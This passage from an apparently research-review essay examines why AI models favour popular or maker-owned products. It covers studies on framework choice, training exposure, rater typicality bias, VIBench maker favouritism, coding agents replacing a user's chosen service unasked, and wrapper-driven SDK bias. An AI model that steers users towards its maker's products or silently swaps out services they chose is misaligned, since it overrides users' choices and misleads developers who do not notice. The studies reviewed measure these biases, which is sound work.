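A larger study gives less encouraging results for documentation. In *ADK Arena*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 51 Python frameworks for building AI agents. Two coding agents, one running GPT-5.4 and the other Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a program with each framework for each of four benchmarks, 408 programs in total, with five minutes for each. The researchers then varied what the coding agents could read. They counted a program as a success if it passed their checks and made real use of the framework, instead of wrapping a thin layer of it around other code.

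| What the coding agent could read | Successful programs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 136 of 408 (33%) |
| Documentation only | 114 of 408 (28%) |
| Source code only | 164 of 408 (40%) |

Documentation alone did not help. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents copied short introductory examples without adapting them to the task. The difference between 28% and 33% could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that documentation made things worse. Some documentation-only runs may also have ended early. With the framework AG2, for example, GPT-5.4 processed about 480,000 tokens per program when it had only documentation, but around two million in the other conditions. The advantage of source code over documentation is less likely to be due to chance.

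These results probably differ from Chen and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A document that shows how to call a function is very useful for filling in one line that calls it. Building a working agent means combining many parts of a framework, and a short example rarely shows how to do that.

Familiarity mattered most when the coding agents had nothing to read. The frameworks that still worked had a median rank of 22nd by monthly downloads, compared with 34th for those that failed. Huang and colleagues consider this a real advantage of popular frameworks, because good community resources make them easier for any developer to use. But their experiment tested only AI developers, so it can't separate ease of use from the models' memory of popular code.

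When the coding agents had both documentation and source code, a framework's popularity only weakly predicted whether their programs would pass the checks. Programs for the 26 most downloaded frameworks passed 63% of the time, compared with 51% for the other 25. (These figures include thin wrappers, so they are not comparable with the ones in the table.) Programs for LlamaIndex, sixth by downloads, passed in two of eight cases, while those for AgentSquad, 40th, passed in seven. The average cost per program ranged from about $0.60 to $3.40, depending on the framework. At those prices, a developer with ten minutes to spare could have the model try both the familiar framework and a promising rival instead of guessing from popularity which one it can use.

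## What produces the preference: training text or the maker's interest

A model may recommend a famous cloud service because its training text mentions the service often, because raters preferred familiar answers during training, or because the model's maker sells the service. The user gets the same recommendation in each case, but the remedy differs. A small provider can publish more examples of its service for future models to learn from, but it cannot change the instructions that a rival writes for its own coding agent.

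Live web searches may play little part in such recommendations. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web while recommending brands in 42 categories but never did.

### Counting names in the training text

The OLMo models' training text is public, so outsiders can measure exposure directly. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counts how often names occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens that two OLMo models trained on, then compares the counts with the models' judgements of popularity.

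The researchers drew 5,000 names for each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) from the public database Wikidata. When counting how often a name appeared, they included its aliases, except ambiguous ones such as "us" for the United States. They kept the 200 most frequent and 200 rarest names of each type, 2,000 in all.

The researchers then asked OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B how popular each entity was. In one prompt, they asked for a score from 0 to 1,000. In another, they asked which of two entities was more popular, and they built a ranking from the answers. As an outside measure of popularity, they used views of each entity's Wikipedia page up to the end of 2024, when the training text ends. The table shows the rank correlation between each ranking and the ranking by exposure, averaged over the five types.

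| Ranking | All names | Rarest 200 of each type | Most frequent 200 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 3 7B, scores | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3 7B, contests | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, contests | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. The correlations they report support a slightly different claim: exposure correlates more strongly with the larger model's contest ranking (0.80) than with page views (0.76). Their conclusion also depends on the correlation between the judgements and page views, which they do not report. Given the other two correlations, it could be anything from about 0.2 to almost 1.

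The choice of names also raises the overall correlations. For each type, 4,600 names of medium frequency separate the frequent group from the rare one. A ranking that put every frequent name above every rare one, but ordered each group at random, would already give a correlation of 0.75. The overall correlations therefore mainly reflect the models' ability to distinguish very common names from very rare ones.

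Choosing between Flask and FastAPI is more like a comparison within the frequent group, since both are familiar to models. In that group, the larger model's contest ranking had a correlation with exposure of 0.51 on average and 0.43 for products. Exposure therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how the model ranked well-known products, which leaves plenty of room for other influences.

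Even a perfect correlation would not show that exposure causes recommendations. The researchers asked which entity was more popular, and the amount of text about an entity is reasonable evidence of its popularity. A request for a recommendation is different, and Parikh found that some models, including these same two OLMo models, moved away from the most obvious brands. Quality could also cause both the exposure and the preference, if people write more, and more warmly, about good libraries.

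A better test would train copies of one model on texts that differ only in how often they mention a particular product. Blankenstein and colleagues came close by giving a model extra training on one provider, which strengthened its bias.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that this affects preference training, because raters score conventional answers higher than equally good alternatives. They call this typicality bias.

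Researchers tested whether raters prefer more typical text using HelpSteer, a collection of answers that raters had scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, using each answer's probability under two base models as a stand-in for how typical it was. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. An answer one standard deviation more probable than the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher score than an answer one standard deviation less probable.

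In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one roughly 54 to 62% of the time. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of these, and another mixed human and machine labels, so human psychology cannot fully explain the pattern.

A preference for clarity could also explain the HelpSteer result. Two answers with equal correctness scores may still differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may be easier for a base model to predict. If so, raters who reward clarity would also favour more typical answers.

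If raters do reward typical text, the effect on the odds is simple to work out. Suppose the reward for an answer is R(y) = U(y) + α·log P₀(y), where U is the answer's real usefulness, P₀ is its probability before preference training, and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. Substituting this into the earlier formula for preference training gives:

odds after training = (odds before training)^(1 + α/β) × exp[(U(A) − U(B))/β]

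Suppose Django leads Flask by 9 to 1 and the two are equally useful. Without typicality bias, the odds stay at 9 to 1. If α is half of β, the exponent is 1.5 and the odds become 27 to 1, so Django's share rises from 90% to about 96%. If α equals β, the odds become 81 to 1. But a small difference in usefulness can cancel this effect. With β at 0.05, an advantage of 0.055 for Flask would bring the odds from 27 to 1 back to 9 to 1. Typicality bias therefore matters most when answers are about equally good, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe it as a tie-breaker.

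Their estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula for Django because they describe the average probability per token over whole answers. The framework's name may be only a word or two of an answer.

The effect on variety is easier to observe than the effect on products. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model write poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after instruction tuning 20.8%, and the version after preference training 10.8%. More than half of the drop came before preference training, so typicality bias in ratings can't explain that part.

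According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), variety falls most at instruction tuning in some model families and at preference training in others. Some models give more varied answers than the people or texts they are meant to match.

Typicality bias also seems to conflict with Parikh's finding that preference training moved models away from obvious brands. Nike is the typical answer to a request for a running shoe brand, so a reward for typical answers should have strengthened its lead. Parikh also checked whether the training had just promoted the brand each base model would have named second, and found that it had not.

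The results may still be compatible, because Brooks may be the typical answer in advice posts. When Parikh offered the models a short list, the brand they later favoured already had a small average lead before preference training. A process that enlarges existing leads would have shifted the models in the direction Parikh observed. A researcher could test this explanation by checking whether the brands that gained most were already the model's most probable answers to a request for advice.

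Models can still give less typical answers after preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recovered many of these answers with a prompt that asks for several answers and a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. In the poem experiment, this method preserved about 67% of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with 24% for an ordinary request.

The method also gives some evidence about the effect of exposure to training text. When the researchers asked for a US state, models kept answering California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to the relative frequencies of the states' names in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. Claude may not have trained on RedPajama, but the frequencies of state names probably differ little between large collections of web text.

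### Subtracting ordinary popularity

Models from many companies often choose Google's cloud services, so a Google model that does the same may be reflecting its training text, as other models do. Maker favouritism is the preference that remains after accounting for this general popularity. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* introduces a benchmark, VIBench, to measure it.

The benchmark has 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service, for example to store files, translate text or pass messages between programs. In each one, several large providers offer a comparable service. The researchers tested ten models, two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. These companies all sell such services or have close ties to a company that does. The researchers counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. The controls were DeepSeek V3.2,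 Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, whose makers have no known tie to any of these providers.

Each scenario had four tasks, and each task came in three versions: a plain description, a piece of code with gaps, and a description with a list of documented services. Every model answered each version five times, for 15,600 answers in all. Software then identified the provider from the code and split the credit if an answer used more than one.

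Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its answers. The three control models, DeepSeek (32.0%), Mistral (33.7%) and Grok (18.9%), averaged 28.2%. Plentiful tutorials and good documentation should lead the controls to choose Google as often as they lead Gemini to, so the controls' average estimates how often a model would choose Google without any tie to the company. Ordinary popularity does not explain the remaining 18.8 points of Gemini's rate.

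The table shows the same subtraction for all ten models. The last column gives the corresponding difference when the models worked as agents. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Services counted as its maker's | Model's share | Controls' average | Difference | Difference in agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 47.0% | 28.2% | +18.8 | +39.2 |
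| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 23.8% | 28.2% | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI, Microsoft | 35.1% | 27.2% | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI, Microsoft | 27.7% | 27.2% | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 37.9% | 25.7% | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | 11.8% | 25.7% | −13.8 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | 3.2% | 0.2% | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | 2.8% | 0.2% | +2.6 | not tested |
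| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | 3.3% | 0.3% | +3.1 | not tested |

In direct generation, where the model writes the code in one answer, six of the ten models favoured their makers by a statistically significant margin. Two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite, used their makers' services significantly less than the controls did. The average difference over the ten models was about 3 points.

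Models also differ widely for reasons unrelated to their makers. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of its answers, 16.5 points above the controls, although Amazon competes with Google. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is therefore less striking than it looks by itself. The size of the effect also depends on the controls. It would be 13.3 points compared with Mistral alone and 28.1 compared with Grok alone.

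The comparison also cannot show whether the preference comes from a company's intentions or its training data. Google may have trained Gemini on more code that uses Google's services, and that exposure would produce the favouritism without anyone planning it. The researchers say that their results do not show intent or the cause of the preference.

### Agents that write ten files

The evidence for favouritism is much stronger when the models worked as agents, using software tools to build small ten-file projects over many steps. The first four files matched the direct generation tasks, so the researchers could compare the two settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services for 71.4% of these files, while the highest figure for any other company's model was Mistral's 41.8%. Nova Pro used Amazon's services for 53.1%, and the next highest was Grok with 28.4%.

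Knowing about all ten files from the start could have encouraged the models to settle on one provider, so the researchers asked three models to write the same files in a single answer, without tools. On prompts without a list of services, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share for Google fell from 79.0% to 43.2%, and Nova Pro's share for Amazon fell from 70.0% to 23.3%. GPT-5.4 Mini's share fell only from 43.5% to 37.9%. Working as an agent therefore greatly strengthened the preference in two of the three models, but the experiment does not show why.

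The last four files in each project did jobs unrelated to the earlier ones and could have used any provider. In a messaging project, for example, the early files sent and received messages, while the later ones translated them or checked them for unsafe content. In projects where Gemini 2.5 Flash had chosen Google for the first file, it also chose Google's services 90.3% of the time in the last four. The equivalent figures for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro choosing their own makers' services were 79.3% and 66.1%.

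Some of this persistence is good engineering, because a developer who stays with one provider needs only one account. But the controls persisted much less than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the scenarios where Flash and all three controls had started with Google, Flash used Google for 91.7% of the later work, while the controls used it for 45.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as the controls.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which they chose the first file's provider themselves. When the first file used the maker's services, later files used the same provider 78.2% of the time. When it used a competitor's, later files used the same provider 50.3% of the time, and most of the files that switched used the maker's services. The provider in existing code therefore influences later choices, but the models were more likely to keep it when it was their own maker.

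### Listing the alternatives

If a model favours its maker only because it fails to recall other services, giving it a list of documented alternatives should reduce the preference. In VIBench, such lists had mixed effects. The table shows the difference from the controls, in percentage points, with a plain description and with a list. Every list included the maker's own service if the maker offered one, and the researchers varied the order of the services.

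| Model | Direct, no list | Direct, list | Agent, no list | Agent, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +30.9 | −3.5 | +39.3 | +39.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +1.0 | +9.1 | +22.8 | +13.5 |
| Nova Pro | +4.9 | +16.8 | +51.0 | +10.6 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | +0.5 | +7.3 | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 0.0 | +9.2 | not tested | not tested |

In direct generation, the list removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for Google but increased the other four models' favouritism. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model differed significantly between prompt versions, which is surprising given the size of Gemini's change. In agent work, the list made no difference to Gemini but cut Nova Pro's favouritism by about four fifths.

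Models rarely use IBM's or Alibaba's services unprompted. This may explain the rise for both companies, since little favouritism could show until the list included their services. A model may need some familiarity with a service, or a reminder of it, before any preference for the model's maker can show.

Leaving the maker's service off the list had a much clearer effect. In a test with four of the models, it reduced the maker's share in direct generation from 26.3% to 0.7%, even though the prompt still allowed services not on the list. Whoever writes the list can therefore almost completely override a model's preference for its maker.

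### Replacing a service the user had chosen

A model can also replace a provider already in the user's code. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on programs that already used a particular service. The models were asked to make changes such as fixing a bug or translating the program from Python to Java. In 11,582 of about 571,000 answers (2.0%), the model replaced the service with another provider's.

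In the case that prompted the study, one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free tool for speech recognition. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

Maker favouritism does not explain most of the replacements, although the example suggests it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced services most often, in 3.9% of cases, yet Anthropic has no cloud platform. Across all seven models, Google's services were the most common replacements, but they made up only 14.9% of the total. Most replacements happened during debugging and translation, where models tend to rewrite large parts of a program. When the request was to add tests or a new function, models replaced services in only 0.3% of cases. Some replacements in translated programs may have been necessary, because a Python library may have no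 Java version.

A rate of 2% is low for a single request, but developers may not notice the replacement. In a small test with human participants, 87% did not spot it and accepted the code. Explicitly telling the models to keep the original service reduced the rate by an average of about 20 percentage points on a set of prompts that the researchers had weighted towards known replacements.

The same study shows that a model can have a strong preference even when its maker has nothing to gain. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers when asked to write new speech recognition code. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google in 8 of the 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had a suitable service, but Meta's Llama 3.1 also preferred Google to Amazon overall. The study didn't do a subtraction like VIBench's, so it can't show how much of Gemini's preference came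 from its maker.

Market share explains these choices only in part. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. In code for cloud hosting, the models used Amazon's services more than 30% of the time and Azure only 2%. Azure's customers may publish less code than Amazon's, so Azure would appear less often in training text than its market share suggests. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which is an odd way to describe a commercial cloud and may have affected the choices.

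### The same model inside and outside Claude Code

A coding agent consists of a model and a wrapper, the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools. The maker develops both, so either could favour the maker's products. *The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments that separate their effects. Its main tests used Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex.

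The agents had to add an AI feature, such as a text classifier, to 25 Python programs. This meant choosing a company's software development kit (SDK), a package of code for calling its models. When free to pick any SDK, Claude Code chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. A developer who uses Claude Code probably has an Anthropic account already, so this default is not necessarily bad.

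The researchers then told each agent that the rival's SDK had better documentation and faster responses, and backed this with invented figures. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's SDK, while Claude Code stayed with Anthropic's in 88% of cases. But when the researchers gave the same requests to Opus 4.6 without the Claude Code wrapper, it chose Anthropic's SDK 16% of the time.

The model and the request were the same, so the wrapper must have caused the difference. It multiplied the odds in favour of Anthropic by nearly 40, from about 1 to 5 (16%) to about 7 to 1 (88%).

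It is less certain which part of the wrapper was responsible. Claude Code includes a set of instructions called claude-api, which applies when the agent works with Anthropic's SDK. In one published reasoning trace, Opus 4.6 cited these instructions as a reason for using Anthropic's models. The instructions specify when they apply but do not tell the agent to prefer Anthropic. In the same trace, Opus 4.6 noted that the performance figures seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI, which was true. Removing only claude-api from the wrapper would show how much it contributes.

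A similar difference appeared when the agents designed systems for judging disputes or evaluating AI answers and had to appoint a model as the judge. Even when the prompt recommended a competitor, Opus 4.6 appointed Claude 92% of the time inside Claude Code, but only 7% of the time outside it. But when the researchers randomly labelled pieces of code as written by Claude, Codex or a person, neither agent gave meaningfully higher marks to code labelled as its own company's.

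### Favouring the maker's assistant but not its browser

Some favouritism appears without a coding wrapper. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. This 77-point difference is far larger than any in VIBench. Yet Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other models did. If companies trained their models to promote whatever they sell, we would expect to see it with Google's most famous products.

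One possible explanation is that models favour what they associate with their own identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this by telling models that they were a different company's model. The models favoured whichever company matched their assigned identity, even when they were told to be Kingo, a fictional model from a fictional company called Ramp AI. Exposure can't explain a preference for a company that doesn't exist. However, these tests measured how strongly the models linked companies with favourable words, which is different from helping a user choose a cloud service.

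Results also vary by company on measures that don't involve products. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examined how models respond to news stories about their makers and other companies. It gave xAI's models a score of 0.15, on a scale where 1 means complete partiality to the maker and −1 means the reverse. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an AI bubble would burst within five years, using prompts that mentioned an investment in a particular company. GPT-5.5 was no more optimistic when the investment was in OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when it was in Google.

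### Which causes have experimental support

The strongest causal evidence concerns the wrapper, because researchers changed it while keeping the model and the requests the same. They tested only one model and a narrow choice between AI companies, but the effect was very large. VIBench provides careful but correlational evidence that models themselves favour their makers. The models it compares differ in many other ways, and researchers could not randomly assign makers to them.

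Plenty of correlational evidence suggests that exposure in training text produces the preference, and the extra training by Blankenstein and colleagues adds some causal evidence. Exposure is also the most natural explanation when a model favours a company unconnected to its maker, as DeepSeek did with Google. The evidence does not show how much of a typical recommendation exposure explains.

Parikh compared the same models before and after preference training, which is good evidence that the training changed their picks, but the reason is still uncertain. The typicality bias explanation rests on a correlation in raters' scores and a derivation of what would follow from it. Nobody in these studies removed the bias from the ratings and retrained a model to see whether its recommendations changed.

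These causes can also favour different products. Without its wrapper, Opus 4.6 usually chose OpenAI's SDK over Anthropic's, even before the researchers described OpenAI's as better. The wrapper reversed that choice. OpenAI's SDK is probably more common in public code, so the model's training text may have favoured the competitor's product.

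## How information about the task changes the choice

A model's default choice does little harm, whatever its cause, if the model drops it once the user explains what they need. In earlier results, a rating lead of roughly 0.075 stars was enough to displace a known skincare brand, while VIBench's lists of alternatives had mixed effects on models' preference for their own makers. Information in a prompt clearly can change a model's choice, but a request can do this without the model weighing the user's requirements, and so can irrelevant text.

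### An early test with facts

The first careful measurements concerned facts, not recommendations. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested six open models called Pythia, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They asked about 122 topics, such as the capital of a country, using 50 real names and 50 invented ones for each topic. Before each question they placed a statement, for example that the capital of Slovenia is Oz, and measured how much it changed the model's answer:

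persuasion = Σ P(a | statement) · log[P(a | statement)/P(a)]

Here a stands for each possible answer, and P(a) is that answer's probability without the statement. A score of zero means the statement changed nothing. A name's susceptibility is its average score over many statements, and it measures how easily text in the prompt changes the model's answers about that name.

Familiarity made the 6.9-billion-parameter model harder to sway, though not by much. The model was swayed significantly less on real names than on invented ones in 73 of the 122 topics when the questions were open, and in 61 when they were yes-or-no. It also tended to be swayed less when its training text had often mentioned a name near the correct answer, but the rank correlation was only −0.23.

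A model can have low susceptibility because its prior is strong, even if it gives the text no less weight. Suppose the evidence in a prompt favours Flask over Django by 9 to 1. If Django starts with odds of 9 to 1, the evidence makes the odds even, and the persuasion score is 0.51. If Django starts at 99 to 1, it still gets 92% of the picks, and the score is 0.11. The evidence changes the odds by the same factor in both cases, so the lower score comes entirely from the stronger prior.

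Resisting the prompt was often correct in this experiment, because the prompt could contain false claims, such as that Slovenia's capital is Oz. A developer's stated requirements are usually true, so resisting them would be a mistake when making a recommendation.

### Choosing among five interchangeable tools

An assistant that needs a weather forecast or a translation often has to choose among several online tools. The prompt gives each tool's name, description and inputs, so the model can consider more than the name. Blankenstein and colleagues took ten groups of five interchangeable tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They used GPT-4 to remove tools that did a different job and to write 100 requests for each group, then checked the results by hand. Seven models answered every request five times, with the order of the tools rotated each time.

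The table shows each model's average distance from equal shares, measured across tools and across list positions. A model that always picked the first tool on the list would score 0 in the first column and 0.8, the maximum, in the second. A model that picked at random would score about 0.04 in both.

| Model | Distance across tools | Distance across positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
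| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All seven models had clear preferences among tools that could do the same job. A tool's position mattered most in groups where no tool stood out. Apart from GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, an older model trained to use tools, the models mostly favoured the same tools, which suggests a common cause.

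To find out what influenced the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, Blankenstein and colleagues altered the tool listings and measured how many picks changed. Replacing every tool's description and input details with random text changed 45% of Gemini's picks. Scrambling only the description of the tool it picked most often changed 42%. Changing the names alone had a smaller and less consistent effect. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern.

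A model has good reason to avoid a tool with a gibberish description, so another experiment gives a fairer test. The researchers swapped the descriptions of the most-chosen and least-chosen tools in each group, which shifted 34% of Gemini's picks on average. In one group the two tools switched ranks, but in another the picks barely changed.

For these tools, the description usually mattered more than the name. In the skincare results, the name decided almost every tie, but the two findings are compatible. Most tools on RapidAPI are probably obscure, so their names may carry little familiarity. The skincare listings also gave every product the same specifications, whereas the tool descriptions differed in wording.

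Scrambling the descriptions and input details made Gemini's choices less even, raising their distance from equal shares from 0.37 to about 0.42. The distance stayed about as high when the names were also replaced with random strings, so fame can't explain the remaining preferences. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that these preferences come from priors that people cannot easily interpret.

### A weak predictor

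The researchers also checked whether seven features of a tool predicted how often a model chose it. The features included the tool's age, the length of its description, and how closely its description matched the wording of the requests. This match was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini. For GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation was only 0.11, which is indistinguishable from chance.

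Together, the seven features explained between 14% and 39% of the variation, depending on the model. Seven meaningless features would explain about 14% of the variation among 50 tools on average, so even 39% is modest. The features explained essentially nothing for GPT-4.1 mini, whose figure was 14%.

Of the seven variables, age is the closest to a measure of exposure, since an older tool has had more time to appear in training text. In the published comparison, the correlations with age were slightly negative for all three models, though none was significant. If exposure drove these choices, older tools should have been chosen more often.

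### Extra training on one tool

Blankenstein and colleagues tested the effect of exposure directly with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They used Gemini to write articles, guides and release notes about a single language-detection tool, then trained Qwen on about 3.5 million tokens of this text. The tool's share of picks in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and ended at 12.8%.

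This is strong evidence that exposure affects choices, because nothing else about the test changed. The exposure multiplied the tool's odds of being chosen by about 24. But the tool's share was still below the 20% it would have had if all the options were chosen equally, so even text almost entirely about the tool did not make it the default.

It is less clear what the model learned, because the articles repeated or paraphrased the description that later appeared in the prompt. Qwen may have become better at recognising what the tool does, as well as more familiar with its name. Articles that mentioned the name without describing the tool would help separate these effects.

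### Filtering, then drawing at random

In the proposed remedy, a small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and lists every tool that could handle it, and ordinary software then picks one at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the distance between actual and equal shares from 0.34 to 0.11 across tools and from 0.42 to 0.08 across positions.

This works only if the filter is accurate. The test used 1,000 requests with eight tools each, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable tools overall and 23% when only two were suitable. If it tends to leave out the same tools each time, it will reintroduce part of the original bias.

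The remedy also treats all suitable tools as equally good. Anyone with data on their speed, cost or failures would do better to rank them by those and use the random draw only to break ties.

### A request that seems to change the pick

The requests in the tool experiment favoured no tool over another, but a recommendation normally has to fit a particular person. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) therefore used real requests from Reddit and Stack Exchange in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*. For each request, they listed one product that someone had mentioned in reply and four popular products. They first showed models only the list and asked for the best option in general, then added the request and asked for the best option for that user.

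The request initially appeared to have a very large effect. The table shows how often GPT-5 chose the product from the replies. The last column shows the score of a rule that always picks the least popular option, regardless of the request.

| Type of product | GPT-5, no request | GPT-5, with request | Always the least popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 5% | 59% | 86% |
| Laptops | 16% | 54% | 64% |
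| Headphones | 38% | 54% | 88% |
| Software | 2% | 97% | 97% |
| Computer hardware | 2% | 95% | 98% |

The same increase appeared for all four models and all five types of product. Yet the rule scored at least as well as the best model every time. The rule worked because Hallak and colleagues had taken the other four options from the top of a list ordered by popularity, so the product from the replies was usually the least popular of the five.

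Such a test can make a model look responsive when it is not. A model could pick a famous product when asked for the best in general, and the most obscure one when asked for the best "for this user". Its score for cars would rise from near zero to 86%, a larger increase than GPT-5's, but it would give the same answer to a parent of four and to someone who wants a sports car. The wording of the question changed along with the request, so the increase shows only that the model treats the two questions differently, not that it uses anything the user wrote. Parikh found a similar shift towards less obvious brands by replacing "name" with "recommend", without giving the model any information about the user.

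For software, a model could take another shortcut by eliminating irrelevant programs. Almost every request came with one of about six sets of popular programs, whatever the user wanted to do. Someone looking for a program to catalogue stamps might see one such program beside four that have nothing to do with stamps. A model that eliminated those four would have used the request only to identify the type of program needed, and would have chosen any other stamp-cataloguing program just as readily.

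High scores on these lists are not good evidence that models weigh a user's preferences, though none of this proves that the models used a shortcut. A rule that picked the option sharing the most words with the request scored only 30 to 55%, so simple word matching doesn't explain the models' results.

### Swapping in another user's request

Hallak and colleagues then ran a better-controlled test on 94 car requests. Each list had only two cars, one from the replies and one alternative in the same broad category. The two were similarly popular, so a rule based on popularity would have been right half the time. The instruction stayed the same, but the model saw the user's own request, another user's request or none. Instead of picking a car, it could answer that the cars were equally good, that neither was suitable or that it had too little information. Each pair appeared in both orders, so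 the table counts picks out of 188.

| Model | Own request: car from replies | Own request: alternative | Other user's request: car from replies | Other user's request: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 65 | 29 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 49 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen-80B | 69 | 56 | 17 | 23 |
| Llama-70B | 55 | 45 | 11 | 13 |

The models do use the request. GPT-5.4 picked the car from the replies 46% of the time when it saw the right request and 15% of the time when it saw another user's. Almost all of this difference came from cases where GPT-5.4 chose no car when it saw the wrong request, often because the other user wanted a different type of vehicle. Switches from one car to the other accounted for only 1.6 of the 30 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 4.3 of the 31 for Claude.

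The models could tell when neither car fitted, but the test gives little evidence that they used the details of a request to choose between two plausible cars. When they did choose, they chose the car from the replies 55 to 63% of the time, and only Claude was clearly above half. The car from the replies may not have been the better one, so this is not necessarily a failure.

The results without any request may matter more for popularity bias. GPT-5.4, Claude and Llama always answered that they had too little information, and Qwen did so in 179 of 188 cases. Many experiments on name-only choice require the model to give one name, and some of the preference they measure may depend on that requirement. The cars were similarly popular, though, so the models might have chosen one if the options had been a Toyota Corolla and a little-known car.

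### Firm requirements

Some requirements are easier to check than overall fit. Hallak and colleagues collected 3,129 recommendations from seven models for 149 car requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission, such as all-wheel drive or a manual gearbox. They confirmed that 356 recommendations met the requirement and 34 did not. They could not determine whether the rest did, mainly because the recommendations did not identify an exact version of the car.

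GPT-5 and Claude Opus together had 124 confirmed successes and no confirmed failures. Mistral-14B had 18 confirmed successes and 17 confirmed failures. The unconfirmed answers could include many more failures, so these counts don't give failure rates. Still, the leading models apparently respect a firm requirement in cases where someone can check the answer.

This looks better than the trading-platform result, where models wrote Python despite a request for low latency. A car either has all-wheel drive or lacks it, but a model asked for low latency has to work out which languages are fast enough. Users also asked directly for a car recommendation, while the developer asked for code without raising the choice of language.

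Repeating the user's needs does not seem to help much. When the researchers had Llama-70B start its answer from a list of sentences in the request, its agreement with the forum replies fell from 22.9% to 22.0%. Twist and colleagues got large changes by telling models to compare languages before writing code. Having the facts may therefore matter less than comparing the options against them, although agreement with the replies is too crude a measure to settle this.

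### Mentioning a product in passing

A model that responds to relevant information may also respond to irrelevant information in its prompt. Assistants that search the web read a lot of text that is irrelevant to the user's decision. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, give the example of a user who wants the cheapest hotel near a station that offers free cancellation. For this user, a review that praises the lobby of a hotel without free cancellation is no reason to book it.

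The experiment used 24 shopping tasks and five open models. Each task offered two products and asked for the cheapest one that met all the listed requirements, so one of them was always correct. Before the task, the model read reviews of packaging, appearance and other things that the user had not asked about. The table shows how many percentage points the reviews added to the probability of choosing the wrong product.

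| Product reviewed | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Correct product | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Wrong product | +19.2 | +17.1 |

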